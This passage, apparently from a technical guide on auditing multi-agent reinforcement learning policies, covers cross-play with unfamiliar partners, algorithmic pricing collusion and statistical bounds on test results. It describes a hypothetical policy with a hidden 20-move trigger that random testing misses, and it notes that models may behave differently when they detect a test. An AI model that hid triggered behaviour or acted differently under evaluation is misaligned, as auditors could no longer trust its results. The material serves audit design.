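The percentage loss also depends on where the scale's zero is set. Adding 100 points to every score in the invented table would reduce the loss from 60% to 28% without changing how anyone plays. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched their pricing agents, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, a loss of 80%, but the price itself fell by only about 14%. Zero should therefore mark a meaningful baseline, such as what the agents would earn without coordinating.

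### Lost conventions and missing skills

A convention is a way of coordinating that works only if both partners follow it, such as driving on the left. If two policies each score 90 with their own partners and 22 together, a clash of conventions is the likely cause. But a high score at home does not prove that both agents are skilled, since one may have done most of the work. The auditor can separate the two explanations in several ways:

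- Script one partner for each plausible convention. A policy that does well with one and badly with another has the skill but depends on the convention.
- Relabel the game for one agent. If one policy passes others on the left and its partner passes on the right, mirroring the partner's view and moves makes both pass on the same side. If the score recovers, the policies lacked only a shared convention.
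- Script a partner that adjusts to whatever the audited policy does. If the policy still fails, it probably lacks a skill.

Pricing policies can lose the convention they learned with their training partner when they face a new one. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning agents at eight cost levels and obtained average profit indices between 0.70 and 0.87. They then froze the policies and paired each one with a rival from another run that had the same costs. Profits fell to about the competitive level and did not recover even after play had settled.

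To find the cause, the researchers traced where pairs of policies led from every possible combination of prices. Two of the pairs had settled on the same high price during training. When a policy from one pair played a policy from the other, play could end in several outcomes, none of them at that price. As in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's rematches, each policy's responses to other prices fitted only its original partner.

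If the new rival also had different costs, the average loss was 72%. The higher profits that remained went mainly to the firm with lower costs. Turning learning back on restored high profits, but slowly. The original training took more than two million periods on average, far too long for a firm to learn while losing money in a real market.

Eschenbaum and colleagues then restricted the agents' inputs so that each saw only its own last price. Profits were then almost the same with strangers as with training partners, and in the higher-cost markets they stayed well above the competitive level. The agents had less information for learning responses that suited only one rival. However, like Courthoud's agents, they could not respond to undercutting, which leaves a policy open to exploitation.

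### Held-out populations in Melting Pot

Agents from one training method may all share the same weakness, and a cross-run table will not reveal it. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, instead uses strangers that the developer's agents have never met. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe the procedure:

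1. The developer trains a group of agents, called the focal population, with unlimited access to the map and rules.
2. The evaluators add background agents, whose social behaviour they have prepared in advance and which the developer could not use in training.
3. The two groups play together, and the evaluators record the average return of the focal agents.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of mixing focal and background agents. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, for example five to two. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority. A policy can pass one test and fail the other, because a visitor usually has to fit in with habits it did not learn, while residents can mostly keep their own habits as long as the few background agents do not disrupt them.

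Melting Pot evaluates the population of policies that a training method produces, so a population can score well even if one of its policies is weak. The score also leaves out the background agents' returns, so a policy that exploits those agents can score as well as one that cooperates with them.

#### What the contest rewarded

A contest based on Melting Pot tested agents from 23 teams in 51 scenarios they had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results to find out whether the best entries were also the most cooperative. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and the reanalysis used seven of these labels.

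For each entry, their model estimates an ability θ for each of seven skills and a base rate ρ that replaces θ for any skill a scenario does not require. It multiplies the seven values to predict the score. An entry with a base rate of 0.95 and a convention-following ability of 0.5 would have a predicted score of 0.95⁷ = 0.70 in a scenario that requires none of the skills, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5 = 0.37 in one that requires only convention following.

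The higher-scoring entries had much higher base rates, meaning they did particularly well in scenarios that did not require cooperative skills. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The organisers had reported that the winner used hand-written rules tailored to each map. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

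The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers kept only the labels associated with lower scores, and some skills appeared in only a few scenarios. They also did not account for differences between maps, so an entry might seem poor at following conventions because the scenarios that required it were on difficult maps.

### Games that do not require attention to a partner

In some training games, a policy gains little by tracking its partner. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 scenarios from widely used cooperative benchmarks. They trained agents with and without memory, using two standard algorithms and ten seeds, then measured how each agent's actions depended on what it and its teammates had seen and done.

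| Property | How the researchers detected it | Scenarios, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful memory | Agents with memory score higher | 16 |
| Private information | One agent's history and current view help predict a teammate's action | 26 |
| Synchronised actions | Simultaneous actions are related beyond what current observations explain | 24 |
| Influence over time | One agent's past helps predict a teammate's next action | 30 |

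In the other 21 scenarios, agents with memory had no reliable advantage over agents that reacted only to what they currently saw. A policy without memory cannot use a partner's earlier behaviour to work out what kind of partner it has, unless the current view still contains the evidence. Training in such scenarios puts little pressure on a policy to learn to judge partners by their earlier behaviour.

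Synchronised actions can be a sign of a fixed convention, such as two agents both turning left at step ten even though neither sees a reason to. In the original Overcooked benchmark, agents synchronised their actions in all five layouts, but their actions showed influence over time in only two. In a redesigned version that hid some information from each agent, their actions showed influence over time in all eleven layouts and were synchronised in nine.

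Tessera and colleagues say that coordination through synchronised actions is often brittle, but note that their measures do not test generalisation directly. Cross-run score tables for the same scenarios would show whether synchronised pairs lose more points with partners they did not train with. Their threshold for the last three properties was also low, because a measurement only had to exceed the average from shuffled actions, which would happen by chance about half the time if there were no real relationship.

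Adding noise to the agents' observations in two games reduced performance more in the game where actions depended more closely on current observations. Relying on a convention may therefore protect a policy from faulty sensors while leaving it dependent on a familiar partner.

### Mixed groups of pricing agents

Unfamiliar partners in a real market may differ in goals and costs as well as conventions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested such differences with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open language model. They kept one agent fixed, a 32-billion-parameter model instructed to value future profit, and varied the other. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. The competitive price was about 1.47.

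| Second agent | Final price | Above competitive price | Average rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same instructions | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Smaller model, same instructions | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Same model, told to value only current profit | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Same model, unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Q-learning agent, still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Did not settle |
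| Frozen Q-learning agent | 1.51 | 2% | Did not settle |

The smaller model eventually reached almost the same price but took more than twice as long, so that pairing would probably have looked like a failure in a 200-round test. The short-sighted agent, by contrast, was told to ignore the future, so no shared convention would give it a reason to pass up immediate profit.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices in the last two pairings to the difference in algorithm type. However, they do not report a comparison with Q-learning agents from separate runs, and Eschenbaum and colleagues found that such agents also fall to competitive pricing when frozen. The low prices might therefore result from pairing an agent with any partner it did not train with. The difference is also exaggerated because the rows for these two pairings give the lowest price in the final round, while the other rows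 give average prices.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked which policies firms would choose if they expected to face opponents those policies had not trained with. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and measured each policy's earnings with its training partner and against a best response. They then offered firms a choice of policy type and learning speed, and simulated 10,000 rounds between independently chosen agents, which is about three months at one price change every 15 minutes.

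When both firms had costs of 1, the choices that were stable for both produced profit indices of about 50% to 70%. Agents that had trained together could exceed 80% with little or no further learning. When the costs were 1 and 0.8, collusion disappeared because the firm with lower costs did better by competing. Most of these agents kept learning during the test. Without any learning, independently trained agents could earn even less than they would have under competitive pricing.

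### People and algorithms in the same market

People are especially demanding as unfamiliar partners because they differ from one another and learn during the test. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), 313 participants took part in markets with two or three firms. Some of the firms used a frozen Q-learning policy that had trained only with other algorithms. Each market had 60 simulated buyers, who bought from the cheapest firm and would pay up to 4. The main competitive benchmark was a price of 1.

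| Firms run by | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

In two-firm markets, replacing one person with an algorithm made no significant difference to the price. In three-firm markets, prices were lowest with two people and one algorithm, because the two people rarely managed to coordinate their response to it.

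Werner chose the policy for its profits, its responses across all price combinations and its ability to recover from deviations. The policy played a version of win-stay, lose-shift, charging 4 if all firms had charged 4 or all had charged 1 in the previous round, and 1 otherwise. A person could exploit this by charging 3 whenever the algorithm returned to 4, then charging 1 while it retaliated.

A person can exploit the algorithm's rule with the alternating plan when facing two algorithms, but not when facing one. With one algorithm, a person who always charges 4 earns 120 a round. The alternating plan earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105, and cuts the algorithm's average from 120 to 15. With two algorithms, steady cooperation earns the person 80 a round, while the alternating plan averages 100.

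Werner estimated that 29% of participants used the alternating plan in each type of market. In the two-firm market, these participants greatly harmed the algorithm and also lowered their own earnings. An auditor who tested only self-interested best responses would have missed this behaviour, which was common among real partners.

### Robust to strangers or hard to exploit

A policy can do well with ordinary strangers and still have a serious weakness that a determined partner could find. The reverse is also possible. For example, a "handshake" policy for the 100-round prisoner's dilemma might defect in round one and then cooperate only while its partner does exactly the same. If the partner ever departs from this pattern, the policy defects for good.

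| Audited policy | Score with a copy | Score with tit-for-tat | Loss with the stranger | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 300 | 300 | 0% | 200 |
| Handshake policy | 298 | 104 | 65% | 2 |

The handshake policy treats tit-for-tat's opening cooperation as a failed handshake and never cooperates with it. A partner that knows the handshake can gain only 2 points, by defecting in the last round. The unconditional cooperator does cooperate with tit-for-tat, but a partner can exploit it by defecting in every round.

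Real policies show the same split. The pricing agents that saw only their own last price kept their profits when paired with partners they had not trained with, but they could not punish undercutting. Werner also tested more complex policies in markets with one person and two algorithms. A person could not exploit these policies and would have earned the most by keeping prices high. Yet prices were lower than with the simpler, exploitable rule. He suggests that people found the complex policies harder to cooperate with.

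### Choosing the partners

The choice of test partners can determine whether a policy passes. In the invented table, player 1 from run W scores 84 with the partner from X and 28 with the partner from Y. If nine in ten test partners behave like X and the rest like Y, its average is 78, a loss of 13% from its home score. Reversing those proportions lowers the average to 34, a loss of 63%.

Luo and colleagues' results show the effect in a larger experiment. They ranked the higher-cost firm's ten options against two sets of opponents. A fast-learning policy from the least collusive group did best against an even mix of opponents, but it did much worse than a slow-learning policy from the robust group when the opponents were those a rational rival would choose. Scores against an even mix are simple to calculate, but they treat every type of partner as equally likely.

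Ten partners that share a convention test a policy little more than one does, so the auditor should group partners by behaviour before averaging. The partner pool should also include agents trained with other algorithms and by other developers if the policy is likely to meet them. A policy tested with human beginners may face different behaviour from experienced people. In Werner's two-person markets, the average price rose from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third.

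A low score can also result from the partner's behaviour. If a policy scores 90 with its training partners and 30 with an unfamiliar one, the auditor can train a best response to the unfamiliar partner that maximises the same score. A result of 32 would mean that little improvement was possible with that partner, while 85 would mean that the audited policy could have done much better.

Developers can tune their agents to a published pool, so the auditor should keep some partners secret and replace them from time to time. The contest winner's hand-written rules show that this may not be enough if developers know every map. The auditor can also change the maps, but should test the new partners on familiar maps too, so that a fall in the score there can only be due to the partners.

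## What an audit result does and does not establish

An auditor who finds a partner that gains at the audited policy's expense has proved that the policy has a weakness in the tested setting. In a deterministic game, a single replay confirms the result. If the players' choices or the game involve chance, the auditor has to repeat the test in new episodes to rule out luck. Finding no such partner proves much less, because a partner the auditor did not try may still succeed, as the trained adversary did against KataGo.

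A clean result can be good evidence about how often a policy fails, but the same number of tests can provide very little evidence when failures are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the hypotheses that a language model gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts and to 0.5%. A clean result on 520 independent prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. A single harmful answer also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because about five would be expected at the higher rate. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.3.

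### What zero failures means

Suppose each of N independent tests fails with probability p. The probability that all N pass is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For large N, this is close to 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Independent tests, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
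|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 504 | 0.59% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

Pant and Yu found no exploitation in 504 late-defection tests. If the tests were independent, the 95% upper bound on the exploitation rate would be about 0.6%. But the tests reused the same 20 environments with different seeds and switch points. If the environment alone determines the outcome, there are only 20 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 14%. If the seed matters too, there are up to 60, and the bound could be as low as 4.9%. Even the 14% bound assumes that the 20 environments are a random sample from a larger collection of games, but Pant and Yu designed them. No trained policy took part in the tests, so these bounds apply only to how often games reward late defection.

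*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a similar choice of unit in a test of an AI evaluator for false alarms. The evaluator raised none on 20 independent components, so the upper bound on its false-alarm rate was 13.9%, within the 20% tolerance set in advance. Splitting the same data more finely gave 54 units and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper based its verdict on the 20 components.

The 95% means that if auditors repeated such audits many times, the bound would be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of them. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that one particular policy's failure rate is below its bound, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out about the same formula. That chance also depends on how plausible a high failure rate was before the audit.

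The formula also requires the auditor to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose a policy fails 4.9% of the time, and the auditor runs batches of 60 tests until one has no failures. Each batch has a 5% chance of having no failures, but the chance of at least one such batch in ten is 40%. An auditor who reported only that batch would make the policy look more reliable than it is. Auditors who want to stop when the results look clear need a sequential method, which accounts for repeated looks at the data.

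### Why the training run is usually the unit

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a trained policy to a laboratory rat, and the algorithm with its settings to the rat's subspecies. Repeated trips through a maze show what one rat can do, but researchers need many rats to describe the subspecies. Two runs of the same algorithm can produce different policies because they start from different random weights and gather different experience.

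Episodes can be the unit of analysis when an operator will deploy the exact policy that the auditor tested, provided each episode has an independently chosen partner and starting state. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) designed the tests in *CORE-RL* for this situation, where a buyer must accept or reject a vendor's finished policy. They ran 10,000 episodes in each test condition but trained each policy from a single seed. Their results therefore describe those policies precisely but give almost no information about what the same algorithms would produce in another training run.

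Most published audits draw conclusions about training methods, and developers often retrain their policies, so the unit of analysis has to be the training run. Suppose an auditor tests policies from ten runs for 100 episodes each. One policy fails every time and the other nine never fail, so 100 of the 1,000 episodes are failures. Treating the episodes as independent gives an upper bound of about 12% on the failure rate, whereas counting one bad policy in ten gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of bad policies.

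Statisticians call the mistake in the 12% figure pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends summarising each independent run with one number and calculating statistics only from those numbers. The same rule applies to partners, so 50 episodes with each of 20 partners give a sample size of 20, not 1,000.

Episodes from one run usually resemble each other without being identical. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard approximation:

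effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the total number of tests, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten runs of 100 episodes and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 episodes are worth about 92 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 20. Kaur warns against putting this adjusted number into the exact zero-failure formula, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

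#### How many runs an audit needs

Testing one policy for longer does not reduce the uncertainty about the next training run. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a 95% interval for the probability that a new run will succeed. When all 50 training runs succeed, the interval is 92.9% to 100%, so up to about one in 14 future runs could still fail.

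A small number of runs can also make a result look more precise than it is, because their scores may be similar by chance. *CRAX* (2026) trained several algorithms with 20 seeds each. The margin of error on the final score fell from about 90% of the average with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. In two environments, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to give similar scores.

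Comparing two training methods takes even more runs. With the run-to-run variation measured in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a researcher needs 16 seeds for each method to detect a difference of five percentage points, and about 100 to detect a difference of two. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a test on Atari games in which researchers compared average scores from five runs per game. More than half the time, a change that made no real difference appeared to help.

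An auditor can run fewer episodes by using the same random seeds for the baseline and the deviation, then averaging the differences in score. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this helps when the two scores tend to rise and fall together. In the earlier example, measuring a gain of 2 points with a standard deviation of 20 took 800 baseline episodes and 800 test episodes. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.9, 80 pairs are enough. Pairing improves the estimate for each policy, but the auditor still needs several training runs to judge the training method.

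#### A search counts as one test

The episodes in a search for an exploit are not independent tests, because the partner uses each game to decide what to try next. Kaur treats a whole adaptive campaign as a single trial. If an adversary plays a million practice games and finds no exploit, those games together count as one failed search.

The auditor can estimate how strongly a failed search counts as evidence against a weakness by planting known weaknesses in copies of the policy and running the same search on them. Suppose the search finds nine out of ten planted weaknesses, and the auditor confirms every discovery in new episodes, so there are no false alarms. A failed search then lowers the odds that the real policy has such a weakness by a factor of ten. If the search finds only one in ten, a failed search lowers the odds by a factor of 1.1. Both figures assume that a real weakness would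 be about as hard to find as the planted ones.

### How thresholds and repeated tests change the verdict

Pant and Yu's ramp-down test raised the deviator's return by between 0.004% and 0.41% in 6 of 20 environments. An auditor who counts any gain would report exploitation in those six, while one who uses a threshold of 0.5% would report none. The auditor should set the threshold before seeing the results, and also publish the gains below it in case a partner can repeat them.

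When an auditor runs many tests, chance alone will make some deviations look profitable. Suppose an auditor tries 100 partner scripts on a policy with no weakness, using tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, five scripts will appear to exploit the policy. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two remedies. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 100 scripts would be tested at the 0.05% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes small, real exploits harder to detect. Controlling the false-discovery rate is less strict, because it limits the expected share of reported weaknesses that are false. When episodes are quick to run, the auditor can also use the 100 scripts as a first screen and retest the most promising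 few in new episodes.

Correcting for multiple tests can also turn a pass into a fail. GS and colleagues required the upper bound on a policy's failure rate to be no more than 5%. One policy, which drove a simulated car, failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes. They wanted 90% confidence across nine noise settings together, so they used a stricter confidence level for each one. The resulting bound was 5.1%, so the policy did not pass. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

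### Average loss and the worst case

Sampling partners at random can bound the average loss without any assumption about how losses vary, as long as they have known limits. If losses run from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

true average ≤ observed average + √[ln(20) / (2N)].

With 1,000 randomly chosen partners, the added margin is about 0.039. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where the audited policy can lose at most 30 points, that is about 1.2 points.

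The margin is proportional to the range of possible losses, so a careless choice of range makes the bound useless. In one of GS and colleagues' tests, a policy's average reward over 10,000 episodes was 26.45, but the guaranteed minimum was −273.54. A gap that wide implies they allowed for a range of about 20,000.

The average loss can also be low even if a rare partner causes a severe one. Suppose one partner in 1,000 uses a strategy that causes the maximum loss of 1, and the rest cause no loss. The true average loss is 0.001, and a random sample of 1,000 partners has a 37% chance of including no such partner. A hostile partner that knows the strategy will use it every time, causing a loss of 1.

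The largest loss in the sample supports a different claim. Engineers use random sampling to test whether a controller will work under uncertain conditions, because finding the true worst case often takes too much computation. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, describe the approach, which accepts a design if only a small share of possible conditions would make it fail. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) gives the number of samples needed for the largest observed value to cover all but a share ε of cases, with a probability δ of being wrong:

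N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln[1/(1 − ε)].

To be 95% confident that the uncovered share is at most 1%, the auditor needs to test 299 partners. With 1,000 partners, that limit falls to 0.3%. The number of partners needed does not depend on how many strategies exist, which makes the method practical for complicated games. But the method does not limit how much a partner in the uncovered share could take.

That gap can be large, as it is for tit for two tats. Suppose the auditor tests it with 1,000 scripts that each cooperate or defect with equal probability in each of 100 rounds. The scripts earn about 314 on average, and the best one typically earns around 355, which is 55 more than steady cooperation earns. The best response earns 402, but there is practically no chance that the random sample includes it.

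### How memory limits test coverage

Some policies are simple enough to test completely. In a two-player game with two actions, each round has four possible outcomes, so a deterministic policy that remembers only the last k rounds can face 4ᵏ different histories. For k = 3 there are 64, plus 21 shorter histories at the start of the game. For k = 10 there are 1,048,576 histories of full length.

If the auditor can show the policy any history, testing 64 histories is enough to learn everything that a policy with a three-round memory does after the opening. If the policy's response to the same history varies, the auditor has to test each history repeatedly. At the 50 repetitions that Pal and colleagues used for a one-round memory, a three-round memory would take 3,200 tests. Once the auditor has the whole rule, they can compute its exact exploitability with dynamic programming.

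This works only if the policy actually has the assumed memory limit. Consider a policy that plays tit-for-tat unless its partner makes a particular sequence of 20 moves, after which it cooperates for the rest of the game. An auditor who assumed a three-round memory would test every three-round history and conclude that the policy was ordinary tit-for-tat. But a partner that knew the sequence could play it at the start of a 100-round game and then defect 80 times, earning 400 from those rounds alone.

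Random testing is unlikely to reveal a behaviour triggered by one specific sequence of 20 moves. The probability that 20 random moves match the sequence is 1 in 1,048,576. A 100-round game contains 81 runs of 20 consecutive moves, so about one random game in 13,000 would trigger the behaviour. An auditor who ran 1,000 random games would have a 93% chance of missing it.

#### Lessons from testing finite automata

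Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s. They model the tested system as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. For a deterministic policy, the inputs are the partner's moves and the outputs are the policy's own moves.

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains why no finite set of tests can prove that an unknown machine matches its specification. If the longest test has N inputs, the machine could behave correctly for N inputs and differently afterwards. A complete set of tests therefore needs an assumption about which faults are possible, called a fault domain. The usual assumption is that the machine has at most a given number of states.

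Even a small maximum number of states can require a very large number of tests. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for each possible last move by its partner. The policy with the secret sequence needs only about 21, because it only tracks how much of the sequence it has seen. Edward Moore described such machines, known as combination locks, in early work on the subject.

The number of extra states is the assumed maximum number of states in the policy minus the number in the specification. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats it as a measure of the tester's uncertainty. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) reports that the testing effort of the standard method grows with p^(e + 1), where p is the number of possible inputs and e is the number of extra states. Tit-for-tat has two states, so checking whether a 21-state policy is equivalent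 to it involves 19 extra states. With two inputs, the effort includes a factor of 2²⁰, about a million.

Vaandrager and Melse propose the more practical assumption that a tester can reach every state by following a known scenario and then making at most k arbitrary moves. They prove that some existing test methods are complete for all such machines, even those with far more states than the usual limit allows. In an audit, the known scenarios could be steady cooperation, mutual defection and recovery from a single defection. With k = 5, the auditor would have to try 62 continuations of one to five moves after each scenario, followed by further moves to identify the state reached. The auditor would find many hidden responses this way, but would miss one that needed 20 exact moves.

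Neural networks with memory far exceed these limits. A network that stores 128 numbers of 32 bits each could in principle have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ memory states. A developer can design a policy to be testable, for example by showing it only the last three rounds and clearing everything else. The policy then cannot respond to longer patterns, such as a partner that defects every fifth round.

#### Where formal verification can replace sampling

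Formal verification proves that a property holds for every case in a model, including cases the auditor never tested. The auditor usually needs access to the policy's internal rule and a precise model of the game. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had both, so their best-response calculation covered every possible partner strategy in the game, with no sampling error.

Verification tools can sometimes prove that the action of a neural network without memory stays within certain limits for a whole range of inputs. An auditor might prove, for example, that a pricing policy never charges less than its cost, whatever its rival charges. Proving that no partner can profit over a long game is much harder, because the proof has to follow the policy's responses through every round.

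If a vendor provides only an interface for sending observations and receiving actions, the auditor cannot use methods that need the policy's internals. GS and colleagues use sampling for this reason. Black-box checking, described in *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing*, is another option. The auditor builds an automaton from the policy's responses to test inputs, checks the required property on it, and looks for cases where the policy behaves differently from the automaton. The method still needs an upper limit on the number of states, and the work required grows exponentially with that limit.

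*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that bounds computed from samples are correct only at the chosen confidence level. When a sample contains no harmful answers, the lower bound on the harm rate is zero, however high the true rate. A formal proof removes this uncertainty but applies only to the game as the auditor modelled it.

### Differences between the test and real use

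Kaur notes that a clean result bounds the failure rate only for the mix of cases in the test. If the partners that cause failures are rare in the test and common in use, the real failure rate could be close to 100%. The auditor can get a usable bound by assuming a limit on how much the two mixes differ. If no type of partner is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.59% becomes 5.9%. Reporting results separately for each type of partner also lets an operator recalculate the average for its own customers.

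#### Learning that continues after the audit

An audit of a frozen policy describes it at one moment. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tracked agents as they learned to play small games. The agents' policies settled in the prisoner's dilemma but kept cycling in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The results also depended on the settings. Agents that stopped exploring at the end of training reached a fixed policy, while the policies of agents that continued to explore a little kept changing.

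Policies can change substantially even late in ordinary training. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* compared the last 20 saved versions of agents trained with deep Q-learning. Within a single training run, the typical standard deviation of the score was between 5 and 21 points, depending on the task and the variant of the algorithm. An audit of one saved version might therefore give a different result from an audit of the next.

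The simplest remedy is again to disable learning between updates and repeat the audit for each update. If the policy has to keep learning, the auditor can test several saved versions and report the worst result along with the average. The operator can also repeat a short set of tests at regular intervals and rerun the full audit when the responses move outside the range seen in the first audit.

#### A simulator that differs from the world

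A small error in the modelled payoffs can change an audit's verdict. In the public goods game, a partner gains by contributing more if the policy's response curve has a slope above 0.25. If the audited policy has a slope of 0.3, the partner gains 0.04 from each extra unit it contributes. But if each player in the real system receives 0.7 of every unit contributed, instead of the modelled 0.8, the slope would have to be above 0.43. The partner would then lose 0.09 on each extra unit, so the policy would reward free riding.

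Checking that the simulator reproduces ordinary behaviour may not reveal such an error. In *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) studied networks of oscillators that adjust their rhythms to one another. They used a learned model to choose changes to the connections that would synchronise the oscillators. When they chose the change whose course a simplified model tracked most accurately, the result fell short of the best available choice by an average of 0.173. The average shortfall was 0.090 for a random choice and 0.019 for the change with the best predicted outcome. In a simpler kind of network, both ways of using the simplified model worked almost perfectly. The experiments used a simulation in place of a real system, so the differences could be larger in practice.

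An auditor should therefore check the quantity that the audit measures, which is usually the partner's gain or the policy's loss. The auditor can repeat the most profitable exploits and a few of the tests that the policy passed in the real system, with limits on the damage, and compare the results. If that is too dangerous or expensive, the auditor can vary the simulator's uncertain settings and report the range in which the policy passes. GS and colleagues varied the noise in this way. One policy, which moved a simulated robot to a target, failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 68% with 10% noise added to both its observations and its actions.

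#### Several partners acting together

Most audits change one partner at a time, as Pant and Yu did with agent 0. This can miss exploits that require partners to cooperate. Suppose an audited policy buys goods from a seller after an inspector approves them. The seller earns 3 from good goods and 5 from bad ones, or nothing if the inspector rejects them. The inspector earns a fixed fee of 1. Neither gains by deviating alone, because the inspector would reject the seller's bad goods and the inspector's fee doesn't depend on its decision. But if the seller delivers bad goods and pays the inspector 1 to approve them, the seller ends up with 4 and the inspector with 2, and the policy pays for bad goods.

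The remedy is to let one search control several partners and maximise their combined payoff. This finds exploits that are profitable if the partners can share the gains. If they cannot, the search must also ensure that each partner gains. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of partners. Five partners can form 26 groups of two or more, and if each has two actions, the full group has 32 joint moves in every round. An auditor with a limited budget can start with partners that share an owner or a communication channel.

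#### Recognising a test

Some models may behave differently when they detect a test, so the auditor should make tests resemble ordinary use and compare the results with deployment records.

### The strongest claim for each type of audit

Kaur recommends that evaluators publish the unit they counted, the exact numbers of tests and failures, and the strongest claim that the design supports. The table lists the strongest claims that behavioural audits can support. Unless a row states otherwise, each claim applies only to the frozen policy and the version of the game that the auditor tested.

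| Type of audit | Strongest claim if it finds a weakness | Strongest claim if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions for every player | The game rewards this deviation when the other players do not react | The game does not reward this deviation when the other players do not react |
| Response curve | A partner gains or does harm at this cooperation level | No tested level is profitable for the partner |
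| Timed deviations | A partner gains or does harm with this timing | None of the tested timings is profitable |
| Search for an exploit, by script or training | A partner can gain at least this much | This search found nothing within its budget, and planted weaknesses can show how much that is worth |
| Rematching with unfamiliar partners | The policy loses this much on average with these partners | The policy keeps its score with these partners |
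| Random sample from a defined group of partners | An estimate of the failure rate or average loss in that group, with an upper bound | An upper bound on the failure rate or average loss in that group, but not on the worst case |
| Test of every situation, with a known memory limit | The policy's complete rule, from which the auditor can calculate its exact exploitability | The policy matches its specification in every situation |
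| Exact best response or formal proof | The exact amount that one partner can gain | No single partner can gain |
| Any of these tests on many training runs | An estimate of how often the training method produces the weakness | An upper bound on how often the training method produces a weakness that the test can detect |
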